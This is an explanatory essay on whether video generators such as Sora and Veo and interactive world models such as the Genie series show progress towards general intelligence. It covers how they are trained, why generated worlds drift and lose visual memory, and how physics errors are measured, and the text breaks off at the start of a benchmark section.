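# Video generators and interactive world models as evidence about general intelligence

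## The releases and what was claimed for them

A video generator, such as OpenAI's Sora or Google's Veo, is an AI system that turns a written description, a still image or another clip into a video. An interactive world model, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, generates a scene frame by frame and responds to the user's controls, so that pressing a key turns a character or opens a door. The intended users include film-makers, game designers and teachers, but since February 2024 the developers have also presented both kinds of system as steps towards artificial general intelligence.

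Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Observer's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, a Real-Time Virtual World Model* (2025) describes it as "A.I. systems with human-level capabilities". Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, complains that the term has no official definition, so a company can announce progress towards AGI without stating how far it has come or what would count as reaching it. Definitions also differ on whether AGI must do physical work, such as stacking shelves or nursing, or only the thinking, and this difference matters a good deal for video systems.

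People who follow the field often give timeline estimates, which are probability distributions over the date by which a stated level of AI will exist. Someone might put a 20 per cent chance on AGI by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040. The practical question is how far, if at all, Sora, Genie and their successors should shift such estimates.

### Two senses of "world model"

The phrase "world model" has two meanings, and much of the dispute about AGI comes from sliding between them.

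In one sense, a world model is a system that renders scenes and lets someone act in them. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) use the term this way in *Genie 2* when they write that their system can "simulate virtual worlds, including the consequences of taking any action". Anyone with access to a system can check whether it fits this definition by using it.

In the other sense, a world model is a representation inside a system that the system uses to predict what will happen next. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes for the child who may follow it, without needing to picture the child in detail. An AI system can likewise have an internal world model without producing any images. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, argued in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that language models developed internal world models as OpenAI scaled them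 up from GPT-1 to GPT-3, because predicting the next piece of text well requires some representation of how the world works. Researchers have to infer such a representation from the system's behaviour or look for it inside the network.

Peebles then moved from one sense to the other within a single answer. He said that with video the world model is "in many ways more explicit", since the data record what reality looks like. But a video makes only the picture explicit, which doesn't settle whether the network also represents the objects, weights and forces behind it. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article on the first Sora, asked directly: "Did Sora learn a world model?"

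Press coverage tends to mix descriptions of what these systems show on screen with claims about what happens inside them. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, writes that world models "build an internal simulation of the environment". The Decoder's *Runway unveils first "General World Model" alongside major Gen-4.5 upgrades* likewise says that GWM-1, from the video company Runway, simulates events by building an internal representation. Both articles make these claims alongside descriptions of the on-screen output.

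Google DeepMind's own definitions differ on whether a world model needs an internal representation of the world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, require one by defining world models as AI systems that can "use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it". Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, ask only that a world model simulate the dynamics of an environment, "predicting how they evolve and how actions affect them". Both texts are about Genie 3, which meets the 2026 definition if its simulations work. Showing that it meets the 2025 definition would also require evidence that it understands something about the world.

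Interaction narrows the gap between the two senses a little. A finished clip shows one course of events, which the developer may have picked from many, while an interactive model has to produce a plausible result for whatever the user does next. Parker-Holder and colleagues show Genie 2 starting repeatedly from the same frame and reaching different outcomes as the player presses different keys. The abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, presents the move from "static video generation" to interactive simulation as a significant advance. Interaction gives outsiders more ways to test what a system has learned, though they still have to judge it from the pictures it produces.

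### The releases

The public argument began on 15 February 2024 with OpenAI's technical report on Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). By the end of that year, Google DeepMind had taken its Genie series from two-dimensional worlds to three-dimensional ones. In 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2 and Google launched Veo 3, both of which generate video with sound (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025; R&D World). Interactive systems gained sound in 2026. Runway announced its version in September in *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), and The Indian Express reported the launch of Genie 4, which also has sound, at the end of October.

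| Date | Release | Developer | What was new | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | Sora | OpenAI | High-definition clips of up to a minute, in many shapes and lengths | OpenAI |
| 4 December 2024 | Genie 2 | Google DeepMind | Playable 3D worlds from a single image, with keyboard and mouse control | Parker-Holder and colleagues |
| 2025 | Veo 3 | Google DeepMind | Sound generated with the picture; stronger physics | R&D World |
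| 5 August 2025 | Genie 3 | Google DeepMind | First Genie model with real-time interaction; typed prompts that change the world during a session | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| 30 September 2025 | Sora 2 | OpenAI | Synchronised speech and sound effects; more accurate physics; a social app | OpenAI |
| 29 January 2026 | Project Genie | Google | A web app that opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States | Rivas and colleagues |
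| 3 September 2026 | GWM Worlds 2 | Runway | Generated sound, and control over subjects and scenes, in real-time worlds | Runway |
| 27 October 2026 | Genie 4 | Google DeepMind | First Genie with sound; human movement and speech that users can steer; free-form edits by typing | The Indian Express |

Unlike the other releases, Project Genie brought no new world model. It gave the public access to one that Google DeepMind had announced five months earlier. According to The Indian Express, Genie 4 relies on several of Google's Gemini models, which ground the simulation in real-world appearance and help keep it coherent, and a language model can act as a director that plans the steps and checks the frames.

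The public first saw most of these systems in clips that their developers had selected. OpenAI's Sora report offers a "qualitative evaluation" and leaves out model and implementation details. Google DeepMind gave Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators, and Genie 4 to a small number of trusted testers, with wider access promised for the following weeks. Sora 2 was an exception, since OpenAI put it in an app on the day of the announcement. OpenAI withdrew the product in April 2026.

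Investors and larger companies have put money into world models. Observer reported in August 2025 that World Labs, the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's start-up, had raised about $230 million to turn flat images into interactive 3D worlds. The Indian Express reports that by October 2026 the chip-maker AMD had bought it for $8.2 billion. Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, another developer of world models, and the car-maker Rivian had acquired a company called Third Dimension to test self-driving in simulations.

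### What the laboratories claimed

Some of the laboratories' claims are about what a model has learned from video. Others are about how the model can be used, especially for training agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, including programs that control robots. Laboratories often make both kinds of claim in one announcement, but the two need different evidence.

In its report on the first Sora, OpenAI concluded that scaling up video generators is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". It cited as evidence several abilities that Sora showed in its videos. People and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space as the camera moved, and things often continued to exist after they were hidden or left the frame (object permanence). A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who ate a burger left bite marks.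 OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale", which makes them emergent capabilities, since they appeared as the model grew, without any built-in notion of objects or three dimensions. OpenAI also admitted in the report that Sora did not accurately model the physics of many basic interactions, such as glass shattering. On the web page that presented Sora, OpenAI made the link to general intelligence, describing the ability to understand and simulate the real world as "an important milestone for achieving AGI".

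OpenAI illustrated its claims for Sora 2 with a missed basketball shot. It wrote that earlier generators would break physical rules to satisfy the prompt, so a missed ball might jump into the hoop. In Sora 2, the ball rebounds off the backboard. OpenAI took this to mean that many of the model's apparent mistakes are the simulated player's, not the simulator's, and argued that a useful simulator has to model failure as well as success. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document published the same day, contains a more restrained claim, describing "a step toward" models that simulate the physical world more accurately.

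In the announcement, OpenAI also compared the first Sora to GPT-1, the first model in its GPT series, and suggested that Sora 2 "may be the GPT‑3.5 moment for video". Readers may take this analogy to mean that video models will improve as language models did, so it may be the most important part of the announcement for anyone estimating when general intelligence will arrive.

At Google DeepMind, Parker-Holder and colleagues list physics and the prediction of other agents' behaviour among Genie 2's emergent capabilities, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter credit Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics". When the company discusses AGI, however, it usually emphasises what the models can be used for. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* notes that the company has always presented Genie 2 as a way to train other AI systems. The company reasons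 that an agent learns general skills only if it practises in many different settings, and that hand-built game worlds are too few and too alike. Its developers wrote that Genie 2 could supply a limitless curriculum of new worlds, and called it "the path to solving a structural problem of training embodied agents safely".

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because, they say, developers can use them to train agents in an unlimited range of simulated environments. Observer describes one such environment, an industrial bakery where an agent has to learn to approach a mixer or walk to the cooling racks. Typed prompts can add surprises, such as a herd of deer crossing a ski slope, to see how the agent copes.

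Google used the phrase again for Genie 4. In the sentence TechRadar quotes, Google applies it to "the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments", and in the next it says that training and testing agents in such environments brings their deployment in the physical world closer. Neither sentence describes Genie 4 as intelligent. In its headline, TechRadar nonetheless responds as if to a claim about the model, objecting that convincing fake worlds do not show that AI understands the real one. Schwartz discusses the training argument separately, later in the article, and is more sympathetic to it. Google's own wording contributes to the confusion, because the Genie 4 announcement, as quoted by The Indian Express, opens by stating that "understanding and simulating the world is a crucial aspect of building AGI" and then moves directly to training environments for robots.

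Runway also argues from practical usefulness, and says that language models alone will not solve problems such as robotics, disease and scientific discovery. It argues that progress on these requires models that experience the world and learn from their mistakes, and that trial and error runs much faster in simulation than in reality. In *Our Research*, Runway states its aim as "general-purpose multimodal simulators of the world".

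In the podcast, Peebles gave the most expansive account of simulated worlds. He imagined a simulator so faithful to physics that biologists could run experiments inside Sora instead of in a laboratory, though he said this would need at least one more large jump in quality. He also spoke of copies of people "running around in Sora", doing tasks and reporting back. Asked whether such a simulator needs a body in the physical world, he said he would not be surprised if video alone turned out to be "AGI complete for building a general purpose world simulator". He meant that video data might be enough to build the simulator, and did not say that the simulator would be an AGI.

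### From a convincing picture to general intelligence

None of the laboratories has set out its case step by step. Put together, their statements form a chain of inference:

1. The output looks right.
2. So the model has learned how the world works.
3. So the model, or an agent trained with it, can act in the world.
4. So general AI is nearer.

Every "so" is a separate inference that can fail even when everything before it is true. Schwartz gives a simple case: a model can produce a convincing picture of a ball rolling down a hill "without knowing any physics". Suppose the ball gathers speed, bounces off a stone and comes to rest in the grass, and no viewer can tell the clip from film. The network may have learned something equivalent to a rule that connects the steepness of the slope to the speed of the ball, or it may have absorbed thousands of clips of balls on hills and put together a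 typical one. On an ordinary hill both routes lead to the same video, so we cannot tell from the video which one the network took. The difference shows up only when somebody asks for a situation that was rare in the training footage, such as a far steeper slope, or a ramp that the user drops into the ball's path halfway down. A network that had learned the rule would still produce the correct motion, while one that relied on typical clips would produce whatever looks most familiar.

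Even if the network did learn the rule, catching the ball would also require deciding where to stand. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal"; it simulates what follows from each action, while a separate agent called SIMA, which Google DeepMind built to follow instructions in 3D virtual worlds, picks the actions. An accurate simulator therefore leads to competent action only if an agent learns from it and what the agent learns in simulation still works in the real world. Schwartz warns that an agent trained on wrong physics may become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation.

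The training argument is in one respect less demanding than the chain suggests. A developer could get useful training out of a model that simulates some physics wrongly, provided the errors lie outside the task. An agent that practises walking to the cooling racks needs a simulator that is right about floors, doors and obstacles, but it may not matter if glass shatters wrongly.

The final inference depends on things no video can show. A robot that reliably caught balls on real hillsides would be a clear advance if AGI is defined to include physical work. It would count for much less if the definition covers only cognitive tasks, unless the lack of physical experience was also limiting the machine's reasoning. Even under the broader definition, the date of AGI would change only if physical skill was among the last things missing, or if progress on it came sooner than forecasters had assumed.

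## How video generators and interactive world models work, and why they drift

Whether a realistic video shows that a model has learned how the world works depends partly on how its developers trained it. Training adjusts a network to improve a numerical score, and it reinforces whatever improves that score, whether or not that is physics. This section starts with the first Sora because OpenAI published an outline of its design and Google DeepMind later combined several of the same parts with user controls.

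### How Sora turns noise into video

Sora is a diffusion model. OpenAI trained it to recover clean video from noisy video, and it generates a new clip by starting with pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

One second of high-definition video, at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 24 frames a second, contains about 50 million pixels, which is too many for a video generator to work with directly. For Sora, OpenAI therefore trained a separate network to compress videos in both space and time into a much smaller set of numbers. Researchers call this compressed representation a latent space. Sora works entirely inside it, and a decoder converts the result back into pixels.

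OpenAI then cuts the compressed video into spacetime patches, each covering a small part of the picture for a short stretch of time. One patch might hold the corner of a window over a few frames. Sora processes these patches with a transformer, the same type of network that language models use to process tokens (words or fragments of words). A transformer lets each patch draw on information from the others, so the patches showing a ball leaving someone's hand can influence the patches showing it landing. Since a still image is a video with one frame, OpenAI could train Sora on images and videos of many shapes and lengths together.

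During training, OpenAI adds random noise to the patches of a real video and has the transformer predict the clean originals. OpenAI describes this objective only in words. In the usual mathematics of diffusion models, it looks roughly like this:

L(θ) = E ‖ x − f(y, s, c; θ) ‖², where y = a(s)·x + b(s)·ε

- x is the clean, compressed video from the training set.
- ε is random noise, which the computer draws afresh each time.
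- s is the noise level. The numbers a(s) and b(s) set how much of the real video and how much noise go into the mixture.
- y is the resulting noisy video, which is what the network receives.
- c is any extra information, such as a caption.
- f is the transformer, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- ‖ … ‖² adds up the squared differences between the network's prediction and the real video.
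- E is the average over many videos, noise levels and samples of noise.
- L is the loss, the score that training lowers by adjusting θ.

Many developers have the network predict the noise instead of the clean video. This is much the same task, because one can work out the clean video from the noisy video and the noise.

To make a new video, the computer fills a grid of patches with pure noise and gives the transformer a caption. At first, a vast number of videos would fit both, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which looks like a blur. The program moves the noisy patches slightly towards that blur and runs the transformer again. Each pass narrows the possibilities, so the broad layout tends to settle before the fine detail.

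All the frames of a clip are generated together, and the process has no built-in direction in time. OpenAI showed this with Sora by extending one piece of video backwards in three ways, producing clips with different openings and the same ending. Sora can also join two unrelated videos by generating a gradual transition between them.

Language models also shape Sora's videos. OpenAI trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions of all the training videos, and it uses GPT to expand users' short prompts before passing them to Sora. If someone asks for a dog on a beach, GPT might add wet sand, a low sun and paw prints. A viewer who takes the paw prints as a sign that Sora understands sand may be crediting Sora with a detail GPT added.

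OpenAI's report on Sora leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the company's interpretation. It doesn't give the parameter count, the computing power used, the noise schedule, or the source and number of the training videos. The missing information about the videos matters most for judging what Sora learned, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether a striking clip was new to the model or close to something in its training set.

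### Why this training might teach physics, and why it might not

If OpenAI adds only a little noise to a training clip of someone throwing a ball across a room, the ball remains visible in every frame, and the network can do well by sharpening its edges. With heavy noise, the ball disappears from some frames, and the network has to place it using the frames where traces remain. It will do this more accurately if it represents something like the arc of a falling object. Similarly, when a person walks behind a pillar, a network that represents people as lasting objects can better predict who will come out on the other side.

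A network with limited capacity cannot store every clip of a thrown object in its training set, but learning one rule about how objects fall would improve its predictions for all of them. This is the best reason to expect a video generator to learn some physics without anyone programming it in.

The loss doesn't give more weight to errors that matter physically. A ball that fits in a square of 50 by 50 pixels occupies at most 0.12 per cent of a high-definition frame, though this share is only a rough guide because OpenAI computes the loss on compressed patches. If the network draws the walls, the furniture and the light correctly but sends the ball along the wrong path, the mistake adds little to the loss. The grain of the carpet or the flicker of leaves outside the window may account for much more of the error, though no knowledge of mechanics would help to predict them. Yann LeCun, a prominent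 AI researcher, makes a similar objection and argues that models should predict abstract representations of the future rather than its pixels.

As with the ball on the hill, the network can also rely on typical examples, without any rule about gravity. In training, it often has traces of the ball from before and after the missing moment. Filling a gap between two known positions is easier than predicting where the ball will go, and a smooth curve between them is usually close enough.

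Training at larger scale could still teach a network more physics. Once it draws walls and furniture well, it can improve further only by getting harder things right, such as the path of a ball. OpenAI presented samples generated from the same starting noise at several stages of training, and they became markedly better as it used more computing power. The comparison shows that the pictures improved, but it doesn't separately measure whether the motion followed physical laws more closely.

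### What Sora could do and where it failed

OpenAI qualified its claims about several of the abilities it called emergent. Sora kept track of people and objects "often, though not always", and it could "sometimes" simulate actions that changed the state of the world. It could also keep a character's appearance consistent across several shots in one video.

Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, is a different case because its world follows rules that programmers wrote. When a prompt mentioned the game, Sora generated footage of a player moving about competently while the surroundings responded, so one network was in effect producing both the player's decisions and the game's reactions. OpenAI calls this zero-shot, meaning that Sora had no special training for the task. But a single word in the caption was enough to produce the game, which suggests that Sora was trained on a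 good deal of Minecraft footage, and OpenAI does not say how much. We therefore can't tell from the clips whether Sora had learned the game's rules or had become good at continuing typical recordings of it.

OpenAI also reported that Sora got shattering glass wrong, did not always change food correctly when someone ate it, made objects appear from nowhere, and lost coherence in long videos. Yet one of OpenAI's examples of success showed a man leaving bite marks in a burger. A system with a dependable rule for eating would not get the burger right in one clip and leave a bitten biscuit whole in another. The network may have learned the appearance of many particular events better than what they have in common, or it may have an early, incomplete grasp of a general rule. Researchers have since measured such errors systematically, which gives a better basis for judgement than OpenAI's selected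 clips.

When OpenAI announced Sora, Jim Fan, a researcher at the chip-maker Nvidia, called it a "data-driven physics engine". A physics engine is the part of a video game that calculates how objects move and collide, using equations that programmers supplied. Fan argued that Sora had to learn something equivalent from video, because it could not otherwise model the pixels so accurately. He also suspected that OpenAI had trained it on footage from a game engine.

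One of Fan's examples was OpenAI's clip of two pirate ships fighting in a cup of coffee, in which the ships stay distinct and the liquid churns around them. But *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* points out that the camera moves until the rim of the cup is out of the frame, and the rim then emerges from the waves. A game engine would have stored the cup's shape and position, so the rim could not have surfaced in the middle of the coffee. One error doesn't prove that Sora lacks any learned physics, but it suggests that Sora was not keeping a stable record of the scene. Fan's "had to" is also too strong, because the loss penalizes some physical mistakes only slightly.

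The philosopher Raphaël Millière's 2024 essay *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?* examines OpenAI's choice of words. In the strong sense, a simulator represents the state of a scene, such as the positions and speeds of its objects, and repeatedly applies rules to work out the next state. Some cognitive scientists think people do a rough version of this in their heads when they judge whether a pile of blocks will topple. Sora's design contains no such procedure, since it removes noise from the whole clip at once.

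Sora may still be a "world simulator" in a weaker sense, if its network represents things like depth and shape internally and uses them to keep the picture coherent. Millière took this possibility seriously. Testing it would involve examining the network's internal activity, which outside researchers can't access. OpenAI's videos can't establish that Sora is a world simulator in this sense, and they give even less support to the stronger claim.

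### How the first Genie learned controls from video

Sora finishes a whole clip before anyone sees it, so it cannot respond to a user halfway through. An interactive model has to learn how actions change the picture, but most internet video has no record of actions. For example, a recording of a game shows the character jump but not which button the player pressed.

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way around this problem. They filtered more than 200,000 hours of public gaming videos down to 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape. Their system had about 11 billion parameters and consisted of a video tokenizer, a latent action model and a dynamics model.

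Like Sora's compression network, the tokenizer compresses the video, but it represents each part of a frame with one of 1,024 standard codes. Each code also carries some information from earlier frames.

The latent action model supplies the missing controls. Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and outputs one of only eight codes to describe what changed. Its decoder is trained to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and this code. Suppose a character stands at the edge of a pit. The earlier frames already show the pit, the character and the background, so the code is most useful if it indicates whether the character is about to jump, walk on or turn back. Over millions of clips, the eight codes therefore come to stand for the main things a player can do.

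The dynamics model then learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the action code. Bruce and colleagues hid between half and all of the tokens in the training frames and had the model fill them in. When someone plays, the model builds each new frame in 25 such steps. The process resembles diffusion, though it is a different method, in that the model starts with missing information and gradually restores a plausible picture.

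A player supplies a starting image and chooses a number for one of the eight actions. The system discards most of the latent action model at this point, because the player now chooses the actions. The numbers are unlabelled, so the player has to find out by trial which one means "jump". Bruce and colleagues report that each number kept its meaning from one starting image to another, and compare the process to learning the buttons on a new controller.

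They also measured how much control the actions gave. They took a real video, inferred the actions in it and had Genie regenerate it, first with those actions and then with random ones. If the actions matter, the first version should resemble the real video more closely than the second. Their measure is the difference between the two degrees of resemblance, four frames into the clip:

Control = resemblance(real frame, frame from inferred actions) − resemblance(real frame, frame from random actions)

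Resemblance was measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality. A separate score, which tends to agree with human ratings, measured how good the videos looked. Neither measures physical accuracy directly. For example, a game in which characters fell upwards whenever the player pressed "jump" would count as highly controllable if the training videos showed the same thing.

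The results did show some ability to go beyond the training data. Genie turned hand-drawn sketches and real photographs into playable scenes, though its training videos contained only platform games. It also reproduced parallax, in which the foreground moves past faster than the background. Real parallax results from depth, but platform games often imitate it by sliding flat layers at different speeds, so Genie could have learned the effect without representing depth. A smaller version, which Bruce and colleagues trained on videos of robots, showed a bag of crisps deforming as a robot handled it.

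Bruce and colleagues published far more detail about their model than OpenAI did about Sora. They trained dynamics models of 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and the training loss fell with each increase in size, which shows that the method benefited from scale. All the components worked on sequences of 16 frames at 10 frames a second, or 1.6 seconds of play, a limit that later versions had to overcome.

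### What changed from Genie 2 to Genie 4

Genie 2 combines the two designs. It compresses video into a latent space and uses a transformer to remove noise, as Sora does, but it works autoregressively like the first Genie, producing each new frame from the earlier frames and the player's latest action. Parker-Holder and colleagues trained it with a causal mask, which stops the network from using later frames when it predicts an earlier one. Sora can adjust the start of a clip to suit its end, but Genie 2 must continue from the frames the player has already seen.

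Genie 2 replaced the eight unlabelled codes with a keyboard and mouse. Its developers strengthened the controls with classifier-free guidance. The system makes one prediction that takes the action into account and another that ignores it, then exaggerates the difference between them. Without this, the model may continue the scene in the most likely way. Even with guidance, it sometimes did so or produced something stranger. The developers published outtakes in which a character on a snowboarding slope started doing parkour and a ghost appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing.

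Accounts differ on whether Genie 2 ran in real time. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) describes it as too slow for that. Parker-Holder and colleagues write that a distilled version, a faster model that imitates the original, could be played in real time but produced worse pictures. They used the full model for their published clips.

Genie 3 made real-time play the standard. It runs at 24 frames a second, which leaves an average of about 42 milliseconds for each frame. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that the model also has to take into account a growing history of earlier frames. If a player returns to a place after a minute, the model must find and use the relevant frames from a minute ago, and it must do this several times a second as new commands arrive.

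The developers call this consistency emergent. Other methods, such as neural radiance fields (NeRFs) and Gaussian splatting, keep scenes consistent by storing an explicit three-dimensional representation. Genie 3 stores no such representation and creates its scenes frame by frame, yet trees beside a building look the same when the camera returns to them. This is better evidence of learned structure than a single attractive clip, because the player chooses where to look. However, the model has access to its earlier frames and could redraw the trees from those without representing them as objects located in space.

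Genie 4 made it harder to tell what the video model contributes, because Gemini models help steer the simulation as it runs. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni keeps appearance and behaviour realistic. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash plans and checks the steps, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. Gemini also adapts the user's typed instructions to the scene before Genie 4 applies them.

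In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most advanced general-purpose model, writes a detailed plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports a demonstration in which the two models simulated a humanoid robot playing draughts. Suppose the robot in such a video legally captures a piece and takes it off the board. Genie 4 has to draw a believable arm, hand and board, but the caption may already have stated which piece to move and which to remove. In that case, the knowledge of draughts came from Gemini, which was trained in large part on text.

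OpenAI had already combined knowledge from a language model and a video model by using GPT to expand Sora's prompts, but GPT finished before Sora started generating. Gemini can intervene throughout a Genie 4 session. Google DeepMind could separate the two models' contributions by running the same scenes with Gemini switched off and comparing how often events unfold correctly, but its Genie 4 page doesn't include this comparison.

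Whether an ability comes from video training or from a language model matters a good deal for the claim that training on video teaches a model how the world works. A well-ordered sequence of events in the first Genie had to come from its video training, but in Genie 4 the same sequence could reflect better video training, better planning by a language model, or both. This doesn't make Genie 4 less useful, and the source may not matter to someone who wants to know what Google's combined system can do.

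### Why the worlds drift

Models that generate each frame from earlier ones drift, gradually losing consistency. The first Genie's dynamics model received frames from real videos during training, but during play it receives a real or prepared image at the start and then mostly its own output. If a door handle comes out slightly too low in one frame, the next frame starts from the lower handle, and the model has no separate record of the door to correct it with. After enough frames, the handle may have slid down the door or merged with the panel.

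The number of frames makes this a serious problem. At an assumed 24 frames a second, two minutes of video has 120 × 24 = 2,880 frames, and the model builds every frame after the first on earlier output. If each frame had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting, visible mistake, the chance of two minutes without one would be 0.999 to the power of 2,880, or about 6 per cent. If the chance per frame were 1 in 10,000, this would rise to about 75 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of an hour without such a mistake, or 86,400 frames, the chance per frame would have to be below about 1 in 1.7 million.

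These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the model never repairs them, so they illustrate the problem and do not estimate Genie's real error rate. Errors also accumulate faster when they all go in the same direction. If a wall moved left by a twentieth of a pixel every frame, it would be 144 pixels out of place after 2,880 frames, about a ninth of the width of a 720p picture. If it moved left or right at random by the same amount, the errors would mostly cancel out and leave it about three pixels from where it began. A small systematic error can therefore do more damage than larger random ones.

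Developers can reduce drift by adding noise to the earlier frames during training, which teaches the model to continue from imperfect frames and correct some of their errors. Generating a whole clip at once also reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it, as the incoherence of Sora's longer videos shows. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe frame-by-frame generation as harder because inaccuracies accumulate.

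Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 still drifts. Visual details can change and objects may not persist, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around the scene. Editing and movement both make the model generate content that the earlier frames do not fully determine. Gemini's supervision has apparently not removed the problem, perhaps because it mainly checks whether events happen in the right order. Such a check could confirm that a robot has picked up a cup but miss that the cup's handle has changed sides.

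### Session length and visual memory

A world can also lose consistency because the model no longer has access to the relevant frames. One example is Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched. The programmer Simon Willison noted in December 2024 that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost the location and created a new world. A frame full of blue sky doesn't contain the information needed to rebuild the landscape. Willison thought Genie 2 at least partly solved this, since Parker-Holder and colleagues reported that it could reproduce parts of the world that had gone out of view.

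GameNGen, an earlier Google system that imitates the shooting game Doom, had a similar weakness. The German technology site heise online wrote in its article on Genie 3 that, within seconds, GameNGen loses track of enemies that have left the screen and of the player's ammunition.

How long a session remains usable is therefore a separate question from how far back in the session the model can access information when it generates a new frame. Published figures often mix the two.

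Parker-Holder and colleagues claimed that Genie 2 could generate consistent worlds for up to a minute, but most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Engadget called the 60 seconds a theoretical limit and reported that the model often began to hallucinate much earlier. TechTalks put its memory for things out of view at about 10 seconds.

Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's environments remained "largely consistent for several minutes" and that its visual memory reached back as far as one minute. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* distinguishes the two figures, explaining that the model uses up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each new frame. TechTalks, by contrast, credits Genie 3 with a memory of several minutes, which appears to be the figure for how long its environments stay consistent.

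To see how both figures can be true, suppose a player walks past a fountain 30 seconds into a session and then explores the surrounding streets. If the player comes back at 1 minute 15 seconds, the last view of the fountain is 45 seconds old, and the model can still use it. If the player comes back at 2 minutes 30 seconds, that view is two minutes old, and the model can no longer use it. The session is still running, and the streets may still look sharp and the controls work normally. But the model has to invent what stands there, which may be a different fountain or a flower bed.

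Things that stay on screen can also drift. After more than a minute, the model no longer has access to the first images of the street, so it copies its own later versions of them.

The same distinction probably explains some conflicting reports about Google's talk at the 2026 Game Developers Conference. TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits* reported that the worlds lost coherence after a few minutes, while TechSpot reported that the current version could keep a world consistent for about one minute. The shorter figure matches the model's visual memory, and the longer one matches the length of a session. But the distinction doesn't explain TechSpot's description of the scene quickly turning into chaotic graphics after a minute. TechSpot also reported that the first version of Genie 3 had lasted only a few seconds, which contradicts any reading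 of the 2025 announcement.

The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. Google DeepMind's page doesn't give that figure. It states only that the model supports "a few minutes of continuous interaction", the same wording it used for Genie 3. Doubling to two minutes implies an earlier limit of one minute, so the comparison is most likely about visual memory. If so, Genie 4 can look back twice as far as Genie 3, but the stated session length has hardly changed.

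| Model | Length of a usable session | How far back the model can look |
|---|---|---|
| Genie (2024) | No comparable figure | 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds (Bruce and colleagues) |
| Genie 2 | Up to a minute, with most examples lasting 10 to 20 seconds (Parker-Holder and colleagues) | About 10 seconds (TechTalks) |
| Genie 3 | A few minutes (Parker-Holder and Fruchter) | Up to one minute (Parker-Holder and Fruchter) |
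| Genie 4 | A few minutes (Google DeepMind) | Probably up to two minutes, from the figure in The Indian Express |

The figures show real progress, but they don't support a precise growth rate. They come from the developer or from press reports, and none has a public test that defines when a scene stops being consistent. A room with one chair is much easier to keep consistent than a crowded railway station, and any scene is easier to keep consistent when the player stands still than when they keep turning round.

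It is also unclear how much these limits reveal about a model's grasp of the world. TechRadar argues that a simulation that struggles to retain what happened a couple of minutes earlier should not yet guide complicated real-world decisions. That is sensible advice for anyone who wants to rely on Genie 4, but a model's memory and its knowledge of physics can vary independently. A model might simulate every collision correctly and still lose track of the fountain, because processing more past frames would make it too slow to run in real time. A developer could also double the model's memory without improving its knowledge of physics.

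A more revealing test would use something that should change while out of view. Suppose the player lights a candle, leaves the room for 40 seconds and returns. A model that only redraws the earlier picture will show the candle as it was, while one that represents what was happening in the room should show a flame that has kept moving and perhaps a little more melted wax. The difference would be obvious with a ball left rolling towards the door, because the ball should no longer be where the player last saw it.

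## Measuring physics errors in generated video

To measure how often a model gets physics right, researchers choose a set of scenes in advance, have each model generate all of them, and score every clip by the same method. Hand-picked clips aren't enough to measure this, because a developer can always find one in which a cup rests on a table, and a critic can find one in which the cup sinks through it.

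Researchers use three main methods to measure physics errors in generated video. Some compare the generated clip with film of the same experiment. Others ask people whether anything in the clip looks physically impossible. A third group measures a quantity in the clip, such as the time a ball takes to fall, and checks it against a physical law. All three methods show that current video generators make many errors, but which generator makes the fewest often depends on the method.

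### Comparing a clip with a filmed experiment

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a widely used test of this kind. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the test with advice from two of its original authors.

The test contains 396 eight-second videos of 66 real experiments with solids, fluids, heat, light and magnets, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A video generator receives a written description and the frame at the three-second mark, and has to produce the remaining five seconds. Some models can also use the first three seconds of video.

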